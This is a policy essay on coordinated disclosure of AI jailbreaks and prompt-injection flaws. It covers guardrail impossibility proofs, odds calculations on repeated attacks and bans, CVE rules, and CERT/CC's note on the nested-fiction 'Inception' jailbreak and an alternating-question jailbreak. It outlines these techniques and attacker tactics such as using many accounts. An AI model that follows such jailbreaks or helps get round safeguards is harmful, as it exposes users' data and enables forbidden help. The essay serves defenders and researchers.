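For the ransomware, the vendor has no equivalent of an owner field to check. Whether a program is ransomware or an encrypted backup tool depends on what it does and who will run it, and the vendor has to judge both from text. It can retrain the model to refuse more reliably, add a classifier (as Anthropic did for Fable 5), watch for suspicious patterns across conversations, and ban accounts. According to AI Frontiers, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Each fix addresses one technique, and researchers then look for others.

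Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C takes a similar view of prompt injection. He compares it with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He advises deployers to distrust any product that claims to stop it, and warns against blocking known phrases because attackers can reword them endlessly. He says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

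His argument is about instructions hidden in data, so it doesn't automatically cover a customer who asks for ransomware directly. *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), addresses jailbreaks more generally with a mathematical proof. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026, and NIST announced in June that it shows "no finite set of guardrails" can withstand every adversarial prompt.

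Vassilev starts with a policy Π and the set Γ of all prompts that Π should block. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt with harmless padding. A checker C(T, p) returns 1 if p is a proof of the true statement T that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so they can output only finitely many prompts, and T is true for infinitely many x in Γ. Suppose the checker could prove T for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about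 log₂ n bits to store n. For large n, that is far less than n bits, so the program's output of x contradicts T. The checker therefore cannot prove T for any x.

Vassilev concludes that some prompts will always get past any policy. This conclusion is less well supported than the theorem. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of computer programs, and a filter could block x without any information about program length. A filter that blocked every prompt would also stop every harmful one, although it would make the model useless.

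The theorem assumes unlimited prompts and computing power. Vassilev adds a version for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, though far too large to test them all, and he assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are prompts. This version is weaker because in one of the two cases in its proof, the statement T is false, so the checker's failure to prove it is unsurprising.

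*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that, for agents that run programs, no guardrail can block every dangerous program and no harmless ones. This holds for any non-trivial class of dangerous programs. A finite blacklist will always miss some dangerous programs. A vendor could still block them all with another kind of guardrail by accepting that some harmless programs will be blocked too, which programmers complained about with Fable 5's new classifier.

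These proofs don't give attackers a method for finding prompts that work. They also don't show how often attacks succeed in practice. The adaptive attacks that broke most of 12 published defences are better evidence of that. Vassilev notes that a new rule can still make old attacks fail. He recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly.

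Neither result suggests that booking 4022 has to leak. Vassilev counts access controls among an AI system's guardrails, but his theorem is about deciding whether a prompt is acceptable. The database only has to compare two customer numbers, which any computer can do correctly every time.

### What lower odds achieve

If the vendor can't stop every attempt, it can make success rarer and failure more expensive. The numbers here are invented, and they assume that tries are independent. Suppose each attempt to get working ransomware succeeds with probability 1%. The chance of at least one success in 300 tries is

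1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A 99% block rate therefore does little against someone who can keep trying. Now suppose each try also carries a 5% chance that the vendor bans the account. Let s be the chance of success on one try, b the chance of a ban, and P the chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned. The attacker either succeeds now, or fails and escapes a ban and is back where they started:

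P = s + (1 − s)(1 − b)P

P = s ÷ (s + b − sb) = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05 − 0.0005) ≈ 17%

A success on the same try as a ban counts as a success here, because the attacker already has the code. The ban helps so much because an account now lasts about 17 tries on average, so the attacker almost never reaches 300. With ten accounts, however, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.832¹⁰, or about 84%.

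If a better classifier then cuts the success rate to 0.1% per try, one account succeeds about 2% of the time and ten accounts about 18%. The attacker would need an average of 51 accounts, instead of six, to succeed once. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a government ID, as with the vendors' programmes for approved users, but if an email address is enough, the attacker may be able to create all 51 in an afternoon.

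Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the odds that a later attempt will succeed, and a vendor that links several accounts to one person can ban them all at once. The calculation also leaves out attackers who develop a prompt on a downloadable model, where nobody can ban them, and try it on the vendor's model only once it works.

For most forbidden help, reducing the chance that a jailbreak succeeds is still a reasonable aim. Vassilev describes the goal as making new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Someone who wants ordinary ransomware can buy it, so the vendor only has to make its model a worse option than the alternatives. Each attacker who gives up reduces the total harm, even if others succeed.

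This reasoning doesn't work for a bookings database. The traveller on booking 4022 can't make a leaked passport number private again. If the agent leaked the booking in one of every 1,000 requests, a script that sent one request a minute would have about a 76% chance of getting it within a day. The company has no good reason to accept that risk, because a permission check would remove it. Low odds of a leak are useful as an extra layer of defence. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack. After the repair, every rejected request for a stranger's booking is a warning.

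Lowering the success rate is also not enough for the most dangerous kinds of help. If a single success could give someone a workable biological weapon, an 18% success rate is far too high. The vendor would have to keep the capability out of the general model or limit it to people it has vetted, and it would have to make that release decision without waiting for the next classifier.

### Deadlines and CVE identifiers

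In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the responsible party time to repair it, and publishes after the repair or on an agreed date. Without a date, a company could keep asking for more time indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University clearing house for vulnerability reports, normally publishes 45 days after the first report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days.

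These periods suit software that thousands of customers have to update. The travel company runs its agent on its own servers and can switch off the bookings tool the same day, so it shouldn't need 90 days, and every day of delay exposes its customers. It may also have legal deadlines. In the European Union, a company that learns of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, whatever it has agreed with the researcher.

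It is harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed. The vendor may block the reported prompt while a small variation still works. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that flaws in machine-learning models are often hard to pinpoint because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the models. The NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless want to adapt ordinary disclosure practice to jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they think bounty programmes could help with jailbreaks as they do with ordinary software flaws. Professional Security reports that their suggested principles draw on the NCSC's existing vulnerability disclosure toolkit.

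Researchers who find a software flaw often ask for a CVE identifier, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. Organisations called numbering authorities assign these identifiers. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* separate deciding whether something is a vulnerability from deciding whether it should get an identifier. Broadly, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A published record needs a description and a public reference, so a researcher who wants an identifier has to accept that some details will become public.

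The CVE rules apply to AI products on the same terms as others. Members of the CVE programme's board describe the rules as technology neutral in the We Speak CVE podcast episode *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, lists a CVE for a flaw in the software platform GitLab that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. This is unauthorized access, so it easily fits the definition of a vulnerability.

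A jailbreak that only produces ransomware fits much less well, because it harms no data or service belonging to the product's users. According to the guidance on classifying weaknesses that CIRCL reproduces, the root cause may belong in a different category from prompt injection when jailbreaking is the main concern. A CVE Programme working group has drafted a playbook on which AI flaws should get identifiers. The CVE Board's minutes record its view that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

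The leak of booking 4022 probably wouldn't get a CVE either, because the travel company set up its own agent badly and nobody else runs that setup. If a product for building agents gave every agent one database account with full access and offered no alternative, that flaw could get one.

The product's maker normally requests the CVE identifier. If it refuses or doesn't respond, MITRE accepts requests from the person who found the flaw. Under the CVE Program's rules, a numbering authority of last resort such as MITRE doesn't have to notify a maker that isn't itself a numbering authority, so a researcher's request may not alert the maker.

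### A jailbreak that worked on eight services

A jailbreak often affects more than one vendor. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. In the first, called Inception, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the safeguards don't apply. It affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In the second, which affected seven of the eight, the user asks how the model should not answer a certain request, then alternates between ordinary questions and forbidden ones.

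CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published its note 50 days later, on 25 April. It told Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, so X had 17 days. CERT/CC described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but added that they pose a greater risk because they affect so many systems. The note lists no CVE identifiers.

According to the note, various vendors supplied statements and changed their services, but it reproduces a statement from only one of the seven companies it lists. That company, DeepSeek, called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and said the supposed system prompt in the report was a hallucination. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as not affected by Inception, although the note's description lists it among the affected services. CERT/CC listed the status of the other six companies as "Unknown". They may have fixed the problem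 without replying, but a deployer couldn't tell from the note which models were now safe to use.

Three months earlier, the CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) had described a jailbreak that relied on questions about a historical period and affected a single product. Everyone can wait for one vendor's repair, but when eight vendors are affected, the first to finish has to stay silent until the others catch up, or its announcement may help attackers use the technique on the other vendors' products. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

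### Whether to publish the working prompt

One argument against publishing a working jailbreak is that no repair is final. When a researcher publishes a software flaw after the patch, people who have updated are safe. But a vendor that blocks a jailbreak has blocked the versions it tested, and a published prompt gives attackers a good starting point for finding others. The CERT/CC note shows that the same words can work on many models. Some of these may be downloadable, and nobody can add a classifier to the copies people already have. Publication also removes whatever protection came from the technique being hard to find.

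Defenders need some of the same information, though. The travel company can't test whether its agent resists a jailbreak it has never seen, and it may need that test to choose between two vendors. Other researchers can't check a claim without the prompt, just as outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models. Attackers may already know the technique a researcher reports. Resilient Cyber mentions that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards with look-alike characters and fictional stories. A vendor also has little reason to fix a flaw quickly if it expects the details never to be published.

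Most of the benefits don't require the exact prompt to be public. A researcher can publish the type of technique, the models and dates, the tasks it unlocked and how often it worked, and share the prompt privately with the affected vendors and a government institute that can confirm the result. This puts nearly as much pressure on a slow vendor as publishing the prompt would. CERT/CC did roughly this when it described the two jailbreaks without printing the prompts. A skilled reader could probably rebuild Inception from the description, so for a very dangerous technique even an outline may be too dangerous to publish.

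How much detail to withhold should depend on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. If it produces only what a search engine or a free scanner can, keeping it secret protects almost nobody, and publishing it in full after a reasonable delay helps researchers. If it gives capable attackers something they can't get elsewhere, the prompt should stay private even after the vendor announces a repair.

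With booking 4022, the researcher can't describe the finding and leave out the prompt, because "The agent will show you any booking if you give it the number" is also the complete instructions for using it. Before the repair, even a vague public warning that names the company could lead people to try. Once the flaw is fixed, that sentence is harmless, and publishing it may help other companies find the same mistake.

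### What to decide, and in what order

For unauthorized access:

1. The deployer switches off the affected tool, or limits it to harmless functions, as soon as it has confirmed the leak.
2. It moves the check outside the model and retests with two accounts, using the jailbreak if the report included one.
3. It searches its logs for other records that the agent disclosed, and tells the people concerned and any regulator it has to notify.
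4. If the cause is in a product that others use, its maker handles the repair and the CVE, and everyone waits until other deployers have had time to update.
5. The researcher publishes once the retest passes. If the company does nothing by the agreed date, the researcher goes to the data protection regulator or the national response team before saying anything in public that would help someone use the leak.

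For forbidden help:

1. The vendor reproduces the jailbreak and compares the output with what other tools provide.
2. It blocks the technique and tests variations on it, and the researcher checks the result if the vendor's terms allow it.
3. The researcher or CERT/CC finds out whether the technique works on other vendors' models, and tells those vendors before anyone publishes.
4. If the uplift is negligible, the researcher publishes in full after the agreed date, whether or not the vendor has acted.
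5. If the uplift is substantial, the researcher publishes the finding without the working prompt. If the vendor hasn't acted, the researcher first asks a government institute to confirm the result, so that the vendor can't dismiss it as unproven.

Any confidentiality terms that the researcher accepted still apply in both cases.

When a report covers both forbidden help and unauthorized access, the two flaws can be fixed at different times. Suppose the researcher needed a universal jailbreak to make the travel agent disclose booking 4022. Once the database checks the customer's token, the jailbreak no longer exposes another customer's booking, and the researcher can publish the leak without waiting for the vendor to fix the jailbreak. The published report should explain that the agent used one database login for every customer, but omit the jailbreak prompt, which may still work on every other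 agent built on the same model.
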